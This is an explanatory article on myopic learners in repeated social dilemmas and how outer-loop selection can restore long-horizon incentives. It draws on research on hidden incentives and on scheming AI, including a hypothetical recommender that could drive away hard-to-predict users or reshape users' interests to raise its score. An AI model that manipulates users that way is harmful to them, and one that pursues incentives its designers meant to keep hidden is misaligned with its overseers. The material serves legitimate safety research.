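# Myopic learners in repeated social dilemmas, and how outer selection restores long-horizon incentives

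## Repeated dilemmas and learning on two timescales

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Economists and biologists have long studied what happens when the same parties face such a dilemma repeatedly, because defecting now can then hurt the defector later. Computer scientists have studied the same question in programs that learn by trial and error. Some of these programs are myopic, meaning that the updates that change their behaviour leave out some later consequence of their actions. This omission matters in a repeated dilemma, where the reason to cooperate lies in the later consequences.

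Often, though, a second, slower process selects among the learners. Engineers keep the training runs that score well and discard the rest, and natural selection does something similar to animals that learn. If the slower process selects on long-run results, it may favour cooperation even where no single update does. Whether it does depends on how far ahead it counts consequences and on who benefits when someone cooperates, two things that are easy to confuse.

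### The donation game

The simplest setting for all this is the donation game. Two players each choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the other player b, with b greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, ran simulations with b = 2 and c = 1, and these values keep the arithmetic easy. A player's payoffs are then:

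| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 2 | 0 |

In both columns, defecting brings 1 more than cooperating, which is the cost saved. Cooperation is therefore never the better single move, whatever a player expects the co-player to do. But two defectors get 0 each, while two cooperators would get 1 each. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out that this makes the donation game a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. Exploiting a cooperator (2) beats mutual cooperation (1), which beats mutual defection (0), which beats being exploited (−1). The usual definition also requires that steady mutual cooperation beat taking turns at exploiting each other. This condition holds because mutual cooperation gives each player 1 a round, while turn-taking averages 0.5.

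If the game repeats with probability 0.9 after each round, it lasts ten rounds on average. Against a co-player who cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move, a player who always cooperates earns 1 per round, or 10 in expectation. A player who always defects earns 2 in the first round and 0 afterwards. The payoff table is the same, so defecting still earns 1 more in any given round, but the co-player's next move now depends on the player's current one. Without that dependence, repetition doesn't make cooperation worthwhile. Against a co-player who always defects, each act of cooperation loses 1, however long the game lasts.

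Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not make it likely. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explain the difficulty using the Folk Theorem, a family of results about Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a long enough game, an equilibrium exists for nearly every payoff at least as good as what each player could secure alone. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach, and for players who learn, that depends on how they learn.

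### Strategies that respond to the last move

A strategy for a repeated game can depend on the entire history of play, so the set of possible strategies is unmanageably large. Much of the research therefore uses reactive strategies, which depend only on the co-player's previous move. After the first move, two numbers describe such a strategy: p, the probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the co-player defected. Wolfe and Plotkin measure how conditional a strategy is by the difference r = p − q, which they call the degree of reciprocity.

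The table lists four common reactive strategies. Its last two columns give the long-run average payoff per round to an opponent who always cooperates and to one who always defects.

| Strategy | p | q | r | Payoff to a steady cooperator | Payoff to a steady defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
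| Generous tit-for-tat (q = ½) | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat, the copying strategy in the ten-round example, handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, and the two take turns exploiting each other until another accident breaks the pattern. Each then averages 0.5 a round when both could have had 1. Generous tit-for-tat fixes this by sometimes cooperating after a defection, with probability q. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) uses the name for any such strategy with q above zero; the table shows the case q = 1 − c/b, which is ½ here.

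Why that value matters follows from a short calculation in Wolfe and Plotkin. Say a player cooperates in a fraction x of all rounds. A co-player with a reactive strategy then cooperates, over the long run, in a fraction q + rx of them. The player's average payoff per round is

b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x.

Each extra unit of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c and raises it by br through the co-player's response, so cooperating more is worthwhile exactly when the co-player's r is greater than c/b, or ½ with these payoffs. Always cooperate and always defect both give a co-player no incentive to cooperate, because neither responds to anything, even though they differ as much as two strategies can in how kindly they treat a co-player. Generous tit-for-tat with q = ½ is exactly at the threshold, and a player facing it gets 1 a round whatever the player does. With a smaller q, the co-player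 has an incentive to cooperate.

The formula is about long-run averages, but the cost c falls in the present round and the return br arrives one round later.

Some experiments use the slightly richer set of memory-one strategies, which respond to both players' last moves and so need four probabilities instead of two. McAvoy and colleagues write tit-for-tat as (1, 0, 1, 0), where the entries apply in order when both cooperated, only the co-player defected, only the player defected, and both defected.

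### Rewards, discounting and two ways to learn

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from trial and error. At each step, the learner observes a state (the information it has about its situation), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward from the environment. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reactive strategy is a policy where the state is the co-player's last move and the reward is the payoff of the round.

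According to the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the goal of a reinforcement learner is cumulative reward over the long run, as opposed to immediate reward. Short-sightedness is therefore not built into the idea. It can come in through the weight that the learner's objective gives to later rewards, and the standard way to set that weight is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise from step k onwards is the return:

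Gₖ = rₖ + γrₖ₊₁ + γ²rₖ₊₂ + …

Here rₖ is the reward at step k (the subscript distinguishes it from the degree of reciprocity). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so a learner with γ = 0.9 behaves as though about ten steps remained. Against tit-for-tat, this learner values steady cooperation at 10 and steady defection at 2, the same figures as before. At γ = 0, only the present reward counts, so cooperation is worth 1 and defection 2.

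Interpreting γ as the probability of another round is useful but can mislead, because that probability is a property of the game, whereas γ is a setting of the learner. A designer can set γ = 0 for a learner that will play a thousand rounds.

Two families of learning method recur throughout this field. Q-learning works with a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each state s and action a, of the return that follows from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. The learner mostly picks the action with the highest entry and now and then picks at random, so as to keep trying the alternatives. When action a in state s has brought a reward r and led to a new state s′, the update is

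Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The learning rate η is a small positive number, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate of what comes next. The update moves the old estimate a small step towards that target.

Suppose a Q-learner with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 plays against tit-for-tat. Its state is its own last move, which determines the co-player's next move, and all Q-values start at zero. If the learner cooperated in the last round, cooperating now brings 1 and raises its entry to 0.1, while defecting brings 2 and raises its entry to 0.2. Even this fairly far-sighted learner therefore rates defection higher at first. The γ term begins to carry information about the future only as the other entries fill up. After enough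 play, the two entries settle at 10 for cooperating and 9.2 for defecting (2 now, then −1 to restore cooperation, then 1 per round, all discounted). With γ = 0, the middle term of the bracket vanishes and the entries settle at 1 and 2.

*Reinforcement Learning* notes that a table-based Q-learner provably reaches the correct values if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rate shrinks in the right way. The proof assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, so it covers play against a co-player with a fixed strategy but not against one who is also learning.

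Policy-gradient methods can do without the table of estimates and adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network, and the basic method, REINFORCE, plays out an episode and then, for every step k in it, makes the change

θ ← θ + η γᵏ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ).

The last factor is the direction in which to move θ so that the action aₖ becomes more likely in the state sₖ. The return scales the step in that direction, and a negative return reverses it. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability 1/2 against tit-for-tat, again with γ = 0.9. Compared with defecting, cooperating in one round lowers the immediate reward by 1 but makes the co-player cooperate in the next round, which adds 2, discounted to 1.8. The return after cooperating is therefore higher by 0.8 on average, and over many episodes the updates drift towards cooperation. Many implementations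 drop the factor γᵏ, and setting γ = 0 in these makes the update for each action depend only on its immediate reward. The return after cooperating is then lower by 1, so the updates drift towards defection.

### Overharvesting

In the donation game, a move affects later payoffs only through the co-player's reaction, whereas in many everyday dilemmas it does so through a shared resource. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) give the examples of fisheries, irrigation systems that need yearly maintenance, and food stores for the winter. They call such a situation an intertemporal social dilemma. Over a short enough horizon, the most rewarding policy is to defect, whatever the others do, but if everyone defects, the group does badly in the long run.

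Their video game Harvest models overharvesting. Five players move about a grid for 1,000 steps, collecting apples worth a reward of 1 each. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and if the players strip a patch completely, nothing grows there again. In a companion game, Cleanup, apples instead grow only if some players leave the orchard to clear waste from a distant aquifer, which earns them no reward.

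A harvester alone in an orchard would need only a long horizon to leave some apples unpicked. With five harvesters, a long horizon may not be enough, because the other four can pick the apples that one spares. Hughes and colleagues therefore identify two obstacles. A learner has to connect its current actions with harm that arrives much later, and the group has to arrive at restraint together, although each member would gain by leaving the restraint to the others. Their baseline agents, which maximised discounted long-run reward by a policy-gradient method, failed to reach good collective outcomes in either game. This is decent evidence that a longer horizon alone does not solve the problem, though it comes from one algorithm in two games.

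### The inner loop and the outer loop

In a hypothetical firm, sales staff work to monthly targets. At the end of each month, they do a little more of whatever brought in sales and a little less of whatever did not. Talking a customer into an unsuitable contract helps meet this month's target but loses the renewal two years later, so staff who adjust monthly tend to learn to do it. However, the firm promotes people on five-year results, and those it promotes train new recruits. Some staff, perhaps by temperament, never took to selling unsuitable contracts. Their five-year results are better, so they are promoted and pass on their habits, without anyone needing to think past the end of the month.

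Real employees would hear about the promotion rule and plan for it, which a simple learning algorithm does not do. The example therefore makes the algorithm seem more capable of planning than it is.

Machine-learning researchers call the fast process the inner loop and the slow one the outer loop. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines the inner loop as the one where learning happens, and the outer loop as the one that uses the results of that learning as data to work out which learning algorithms do best. The interval, T, is the number of inner steps for each outer step, and for the firm it is 60 months. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes evolution as an outer loop that tunes the characteristics of organisms to the environments they will meet, while each organism learns within its lifetime.

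The outer loop changes different things in different systems. It may copy successful policies directly, as in population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst learners with altered copies of the best. It may instead change the learners' reward and leave their behaviour to the inner loop. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) did this for Harvest and Cleanup in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Their agents learned on the fast timescale with a fixed extra term in their reward, and evolution adjusted that term on the slow timescale. The outer loop may also replace the learning rule, as in the model of McAvoy and colleagues, where players revise their strategies often but switch learning rules only occasionally, based on the payoffs each rule has produced.

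A long evaluation interval determines only how much of the future counts. Suppose a salesperson spends her afternoons helping colleagues close deals. Unless they return the favour, even five years of her own sales figures will not reflect her help, and she will lose out to somebody who helped no one. If the firm wants its promotions to favour people like her, it has to look at her whole team's results.

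## What it means for a learner to be myopic

The sales staff in the example ignore everything that happens after the end of the month. Learning algorithms stop counting consequences at different points, and researchers call several of the resulting learners myopic. The surest way to tell them apart is to check which term is missing from each learner's update.

### What an update can leave out

In the most extreme form of myopia, a learner optimizes only the reward from the current step. A learner with γ = 0, or per-step learner, does this because the setting removes every term after rₖ from the return and the term γ max Q(s′, a′) from the Q-learning target.

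Krueger and colleagues devised a very small test for such learners, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| | Agent cooperated at the last step | Agent defected at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates now** | 0 | −1 |
| **Agent defects now** | ½ | −½ |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by ½ now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so the task is a donation game with c = ½ and b = 1 in which the giver is also the recipient. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −½. A per-step learner's update includes the immediate loss of ½ but not the later gain of 1.

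Many learners do count rewards from later steps, but only up to the end of the current training episode, such as one game of chess. If the episode ends at step K, the return from step k is rₖ + γrₖ₊₁ + … + γᴷ⁻ᵏr_K, which leaves out every reward after step K. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a button that brings a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that presses it every time gets −9 per episode after the first, while one that never presses it gets 0. Raising γ doesn't fix this, because the −10 falls outside the sum.

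It isn't always obvious where an episode ends. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode, which is whatever unit the designers call an episode, from the incentivized episode, which is the span of time over which training directly pushes the learner to care about consequences. Suppose that each day an agent can take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Calling a day an episode does not settle whether training will push the agent to give. Carlsmith thinks basic policy-gradient methods push it to take the 1, because they compare actions within a day and give no credit to whatever made the day a good one, though he says he is still unsure of the details. With language models, the intuitive episode can be shorter than the incentivized one. Someone might call the prediction of a single word an episode, but training also pushes the model to do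 work that helps with later words.

A learner can also count every round of an endless game and still ignore the fact that its co-player is learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write the update of such a naive learner as

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

V₁ is player 1's expected long-run payoff when the two players' policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁, and δ is the step size. The update treats θ₂ as a constant. But if the co-player is learning too, it will shortly move θ₂ by η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), and that step depends on θ₁. To first order, the naive learner's update therefore lacks the term

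δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in player 1's policy alters the co-player's next learning step, and ∇₂V₁ measures how that alteration affects player 1's expected return.

The naive update ignores how player 1's policy affects the co-player's learning. In an example with b = 2 and c = 1, player 1 cooperates with probability p = 0.8 after the co-player has cooperated, and never after it has defected. The co-player ignores player 1's moves, cooperates in a fraction x = 0.5 of all rounds, and learns by adjusting x. Player 1's average payoff is 2x − px, which falls by 0.5 per unit of p, so the naive update lowers p. But the co-player's average payoff is 2px − x, so a higher p gives it more reason to raise x. With a learning rate of 0.1, each extra unit of p adds 0.2 to the co-player's next step, and each unit of x is worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 to player 1. The naive update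 therefore omits a benefit of 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 per unit of p from a single co-player learning step, about half the 0.5 loss.

A per-step learner ignores later rewards, so it also ignores later episodes and changes in a co-player's policy, which can affect it only through those rewards. A learner that ignores changes in a co-player's policy doesn't necessarily ignore the rest, since a naive learner may have γ close to 1, and in an endless game it has no episode boundary.

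### How researchers use the word

Krueger and colleagues call a learner myopic when γ = 0. Wolfe and Plotkin instead apply the term to players that climb the gradient of their average payoff in an infinitely repeated game, where a round far in the future counts as much as the present one. In their sense, players are myopic because each update makes only a small, local change in whichever direction raises the payoff fastest at that moment, rather than working out the best strategy and jumping to it. The players are also naive learners, since each update takes everybody else's current strategy as given.

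The two usages lead to different predictions. For the learners that Wolfe and Plotkin study, an extra unit of cooperation is worth br − c, so they have a reason to cooperate with a sufficiently reciprocal co-player. At γ = 0, the br term drops out and an extra unit of cooperation is worth −c, whatever the co-player does. Wolfe and Plotkin's finding that myopic learners can sustain cooperation is therefore not evidence against the claim that γ = 0 removes the direct incentive to cooperate.

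In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) apply a stricter standard. They call even the method of Foerster and colleagues myopic, although it adds the missing term to the naive update, because it anticipates only the next few learning steps of a co-player who may go on learning for hundreds. By that standard, almost every learner in this field is myopic about something, so the word means little unless the author says which consequences the update ignores.

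### Myopic and selfish learners

Wolfe and Plotkin describe their learners as both selfish and myopic, which are separate properties. A selfish learner maximises only its own reward, but it may do so over a short or long horizon.

A learner can be selfish without being myopic. The Q-learner with γ = 0.9 learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat only because cooperation raises its own later payoffs. Foerster and colleagues had two learners play each other, each maximising its own return while accounting for the effect of its policy on the other's next update. These pairs learned to reciprocate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although neither learner's objective included the other's welfare.

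A learner can also be myopic without being selfish. Suppose a per-step learner's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs in the donation game. Cooperating immediately raises that sum by b − c, which is 1 with the usual values, so the learner cooperates even though γ = 0. The co-player's payoff can also have less than full weight. If the reward is the learner's own payoff plus w times the co-player's, cooperating adds wb − c, which is positive when w > c/b. For a selfish learner with a long horizon, the co-player's degree of reciprocity must pass the same threshold. The selfish learner gets the benefit back through the co-player's response, whereas the unselfish learner's reward already includes it. Wolfe and Plotkin mention an existing method of roughly this kind, in which gradient learners give some weight to the group's average payoff.

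The distinction between myopia and selfishness matters because myopia calls for a longer horizon and selfishness for a broader reward. In the game that an agent plays against its own past, cooperating benefits only the agent itself one step later, so a longer horizon is enough to make it cooperate. A longer horizon would not make a selfish learner cooperate with a co-player that always defects.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

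Krueger and colleagues define terms for describing an incentive that an update ignores. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

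Their illustration is a system that recommends articles and scores points for predicting what users will click. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, the system has an incentive to drive the difficult ones away, because doing so would raise its score. A myopic algorithm hides this incentive because its updates ignore how its recommendations affect who comes back. An outer loop that compares the scores of several recommenders over a longer period can reveal it. Even then, the recommenders may not drive users away, because it may be too hard to learn which articles do so, or because they may gain more by changing the interests of the users who stay.

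The same steps appear in the ten-round donation game against tit-for-tat. If performance means total payoff over the game, an incentive to cooperate is present. It is hidden from a per-step Q-learner and revealed to one with γ = 0.9. But even the second learner rates defection higher early in training, so it will not yet be pursuing the incentive if the designers stop training then.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden, because a learner that never cooperates may lack the incentive, or may lack the capacity, training or luck to act on it. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their test game simple enough that they could expect the agent to act on any revealed incentive.

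Cooperation is not conclusive evidence that a learner is responding to the long-term incentive either, because hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour, which may still occur by accident. Setting γ to zero also does not guarantee that the incentive stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues ran 30 Q-learners with γ = 0 in the game against the agent's own past, and 10 of them learned to cooperate most of the time. This happened only with a special initialisation that included an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Even so, a designer who sets γ to zero still has to check that the incentive is hidden.

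### The update and the policy it produces

So far, "myopic" has described how a learner is updated. Whether the trained policy behaves or reasons short-sightedly is a separate question, so *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition but does not ensure it.

Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. Training could leave it with the goal of collecting as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour during the ten minutes, the training updates cannot favour the shorter-term one. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected anyone for results a trillion years away, yet some people care about the world that far in the future. Short-horizon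 feedback can even push a policy towards long-horizon goals. A company might reward a model immediately for decisions that its supervisors expect to raise long-term profit. If the supervisors judge well enough, the policy that earns the most immediate reward may be one that aims at long-term profit.

Short-sighted reasoning can also produce behaviour that looks far-sighted. Suppose the agent with the button cares only about its reward in the current episode, but believes its predecessor was so similar to it that the two must have made the same choice. If it presses, it expects that its predecessor pressed too, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it expects 0, so it refrains, as would an agent that cared about every episode. An agent whose only goal is to leave the button alone in the current episode would behave the same way. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence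 of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, so behaviour alone can't show how far ahead an agent is thinking.

An outer loop may not turn myopic learners into agents that plan for the long run. Suppose it keeps whichever harvesting policies gather the most apples over 1,000 steps. The survivors will probably leave some apples on every patch. One might do this because it uses a model of how apples regrow to predict the result of each action, then picks the best action. Another might just have a habit of leaving the last three apples. The outer loop selects on results that have already occurred, so we can safely infer only that the survivors behave in ways resembling what worked before.

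A reasonable reply is that planners adapt faster. If the apples begin to grow back more slowly, a planner that knows about the change can adjust immediately, while the policy with the habit keeps losing harvests until further learning or selection corrects it. Selection should therefore favour planners where conditions change often. This is plausible, but it requires the planner's predictions to be accurate enough that the action it rates highest isn't merely the one whose value it overestimates most. It also requires that other players can't exploit its prediction errors, and that no easier-to-find habit does just as well. Designers can avoid the problem by building in a planning procedure from the start, so that the outer loop only has to tune it.

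Changing the game would help distinguish a selfish planner from a learner with a habit of cooperating. If an experimenter replaced tit-for-tat with a co-player who always defects, and told the learner, a selfish planner would stop cooperating before it lost a round, while a learner with a habit would have to lose some rounds first. Some experiments rule out planning by design. In the policy-gradient version of the game against the agent's own past, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent a policy consisting of one number, its probability of defecting. Such a policy cannot contain a plan, so any cooperation that selection produces in it is a habit.

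## Why myopic learning removes the incentive to cooperate

In the donation game, a per-step learner's updates push it towards defection by the same amount in every state. These updates provide no incentive to cooperate, so an outer loop would have to restore it.

### The per-step learner

In any single round, defecting earns c more than cooperating, whatever the co-player does. This holds even against tit-for-tat, because its move depends on what the learner did in the previous round, not on what the learner does in this one.

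With the usual payoffs of b = 2 and c = 1, a Q-learner with γ = 0 that plays against tit-for-tat ends up with four estimates:

| Learner's last move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 1 | 2 |
| Defected | −1 | 0 |

All four entries are correct estimates of immediate reward, so further training won't change them. They also contain the information that would justify cooperating. The best entry is 2 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, so having cooperated last round raises the best reward available in this round by 2, which is more than the 1 the learner gave up by cooperating. But at γ = 0, the update has no term that connects an action with the row it leads to. The learner therefore defects in every round and earns 0, when it could have earned 1.

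A policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 drifts towards defection for the same reason, even when both players are cooperating and doing well.

### How much the next round has to count

Raising γ eventually reverses this, and against tit-for-tat it is easy to work out where. Let xₖ be 1 if the learner cooperates at step k and 0 if it defects. Tit-for-tat copies the previous move, so the learner's reward at step k is bxₖ₋₁ − cxₖ. Adding up the discounted rewards from step 0 onwards gives

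G₀ = bx₋₁ + (γb − c)(x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …).

The first term depends on a move the learner has already made. Each act of cooperation after that adds γb − c, discounted according to the step at which it happens, because the learner loses c immediately and gains b one round later. Cooperating therefore increases the learner's return when γ is above c/b, which is ½ with the usual payoffs, and makes no difference at exactly that value. With those payoffs, the net gain from an act of cooperation is −0.2 at γ = 0.4, 0.2 at γ = 0.6 and 0.8 at γ = 0.9. The last figure is the gap between the Q-values of 10 and 9.2 in the earlier example.

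Each act adds its own term to the sum, so the threshold is the same in every state. A learner above the threshold should always cooperate with tit-for-tat, and a learner below it never should.

The threshold rises if the co-player responds less reliably. Against a reactive strategy with degree of reciprocity r, cooperating raises the chance that the co-player cooperates in the next round by only r, so the net value of cooperating is γbr − c. Against a generous tit-for-tat player with q = 0.3 (r = 0.7), γ has to exceed 0.71. With q = ½, γ would have to exceed 1, so no learner has an incentive to cooperate.

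Delay also weakens the incentive to cooperate, because the benefit shrinks to γᵏb if the reply comes k rounds later. A learner with γ = 0.9 still has a reason to cooperate when the reply takes six rounds, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, but not when it takes seven. Even with γ = 0.99, the limit is 68 rounds. A learner that is far-sighted enough for one dilemma can therefore be too myopic for another. This matters in games like Harvest, where the damage from a stripped patch lasts for the rest of a 1,000-step episode.

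### The same threshold without a second player

A learner in a two-player game might defect because it ignores the future or because the other player gives it no reason to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues rule out the second explanation with a game in which the agent's own previous action takes the place of the other player's move. The table compares this game's rewards with those of a donation game with b = 1 and c = ½.

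| Last action | Action now | Donation game payoff | Reward in the past-self game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defected | Defect | 0 | −½ |
| Defected | Cooperate | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | Defect | 1 | ½ |
| Cooperated | Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Every reward is the donation payoff minus ½, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which action is better. A co-player that always copies the agent's last action is playing tit-for-tat, so the earlier formula applies. Cooperating is worth γ − ½, and the threshold for γ is again ½.

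Krueger and colleagues trained agents on this game using REINFORCE with γ = 0. Each agent's initial probability of defecting was random, centred on 50%. Without an outer loop, the agents almost always learned to defect, even though each agent's defection harmed only itself. This is good evidence that a short horizon is enough to remove the incentive to cooperate, even when no other agent is present to exploit a cooperator.

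Krueger and colleagues count defection as passing the test because they want long-term incentives, such as a recommender's incentive to drive away difficult users, to stay hidden from the learner.

### Learners that count every round

The naive learners studied by Wolfe and Plotkin take future rounds into account, since every round has equal weight in their average payoff. Whether they have an incentive to cooperate depends on the co-player.

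Suppose both players use reactive strategies, with probabilities p₁ and q₁ for player 1 and p₂ and q₂ for player 2. Their long-run rates of cooperation, x₁ and x₂, depend on each other:

x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂ and x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.

As in the earlier calculation for reactive strategies, player 1's average payoff is

bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Player 1's own probabilities appear only inside x₁. Solving the two equations gives x₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂)/(1 − r₁r₂), and the slopes of player 1's payoff are then

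- in p₁: (br₂ − c) · x₂/(1 − r₁r₂)
- in q₁: (br₂ − c) · (1 − x₂)/(1 − r₁r₂).

The factors after br₂ − c are easy to interpret. Raising p₁ makes a difference only after player 2 has cooperated, which happens in a fraction x₂ of rounds, and raising q₁ only in the remaining fraction. Dividing by 1 − r₁r₂ accounts for feedback between the players, since an extra act of cooperation makes player 2 more likely to cooperate, which makes player 1 more likely to cooperate again. None of these factors is negative, so the sign of br₂ − c determines whether player 1 learns to cooperate more or less, and the update moves p₁ and q₁ in the same direction.

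Suppose player 1 has p₁ = 0.6 and q₁ = 0.4 and faces a co-player with q₂ = 0.2. The co-player's p₂ is 0.5 in the first row and 0.9 in the second.

| Co-player's reciprocity r₂ | br₂ − c | Slope in p₁ | Slope in q₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| 0.7 | +0.4 | +0.26 | +0.21 |

Player 1's reciprocity has no effect on the sign of these slopes, but it determines the sign of player 2's slopes, which contain br₁ − c. Each learner's reciprocity gives the other a reason to cooperate, but a naive learner's update does not credit the learner for this effect.

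### How two naive learners drive each other down

The trouble starts when both players learn and neither is reciprocal enough. Suppose both begin with p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, so that r = 0.3, and both follow their gradients with a learning rate of 0.1. The formulas above then give this sequence:

| Updates | p | q | r | Payoff per round to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
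| 1 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |

At the first update, each player changes its strategy in a way that would have raised its payoff from 0.286 to 0.297 if the other's strategy had stayed the same. Because both change, both payoffs fall to 0.248, and the same thing happens at every later update. After nine updates, each player still cooperates 46% of the time after the other cooperates, but never after the other defects, so once both have defected, neither cooperates again.

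The degree of reciprocity, r, rises along the way because q falls faster than p, but it never climbs back over the threshold of ½. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if two or more identical learners start with r below c/b, r stays below c/b and neither p nor q ever rises. The proof requires the learning rate times b to be at most (1 − c/b)², so that no single step can jump over the threshold. Here that product is 0.2 and the limit is 0.25. Wolfe and Plotkin also keep every probability slightly above zero to allow for mistakes, in which case p keeps falling until both players almost always defect.

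The same updates raise both players' payoffs if their reciprocity, r, starts above ½. Two identical learners with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 earn 0.5 a round at first. Their reciprocity is 0.8, so both raise both probabilities, and after two updates p reaches 1 and each earns 1 a round. But if p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, r exceeds ½ only one time in eight. In simulations with a richer set of strategies, McAvoy and colleagues found that about 6% of selfish pairs reached mutual cooperation.

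A larger group does not help by itself either. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners with random starting strategies. Each learner played all the others and learned from its average payoff. Random strategies have an average reciprocity of zero, and at the start every possible strategy, including tit-for-tat, had a payoff gradient towards less cooperation. When all the learners had the same learning rate, the population ended in near-total defection, with payoffs close to zero. The outcome was very different when learning rates varied.

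### What the gradient leaves out

The term br₂ accounts for player 2's replies within the game, but the naive gradient omits how player 1's behaviour affects what player 2 learns. This effect can be large over many updates.

Suppose one of the two learners with r = 0.3, player 1, stops following its gradient. It raises p₁ to 0.9, keeps q₁ at 0.2, and holds that strategy while player 2 keeps learning. Player 1's payoff immediately falls from 0.29 to 0.23, which is why its gradient points the other way. But its reciprocity is now 0.7, so player 2 has an incentive to cooperate and starts to raise both of its probabilities. After two of player 2's updates, player 1 earns 0.31, more than at the start, and after sixteen it earns about 1.

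This gain depends on player 2 changing its strategy, so raising γ can't create the missing incentive to cooperate. Some learning rules do create it by anticipating the co-player's updates.

This omission explains only part of the collapse. When both players' payoffs dropped to 0.248, most of the harm to each came from a step that the other was about to take anyway. Player 1 could not affect player 2's current update, only later ones.

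### Which cooperative pairs are stable

The results so far assume either a fixed co-player or reactive strategies. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed pairs of Q-learners in which both players learn and remember the last move of each player. They proved that a pair of strategies is stable under learning if, after every possible outcome, each strategy's prescribed action brings a strictly higher discounted return than the alternative. They could then find the stable pairs by algebra instead of simulation.

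Tit-for-tat is not one of them. When γ is above c/b, a learner facing tit-for-tat does best to cooperate in every state, including right after a defection. It therefore drifts to unconditional cooperation, which leaves its partner with no reason to cooperate. When γ is below c/b, the learner drifts to permanent defection.

If the learners rarely make random moves, each of two cooperative strategies can be stable when both players use it. Grim trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. One defection therefore ends all future cooperation, so the pair is stable when γ > c/b. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if the two players' last moves matched and defects if they differed. After a single defection, both players defect once and then resume cooperating. The defector saves c but loses b − c in the next round, so the pair is stable when γ > c/(b − c). With b = 2 and c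 = 1, γ would have to exceed 1, so win-stay, lose-shift can't be stable.

A longer horizon doesn't always make cooperation more stable. When 1% of moves are random, b = 5 and c = 1, grim trigger is stable under the formulas of Geng and colleagues only for γ between about 0.20 and 0.985. Above that range, a learner is so patient that it does better to keep cooperating after a breakdown, because the other player may cooperate by accident in the same round. It therefore stops carrying out the punishment that grim trigger depends on.

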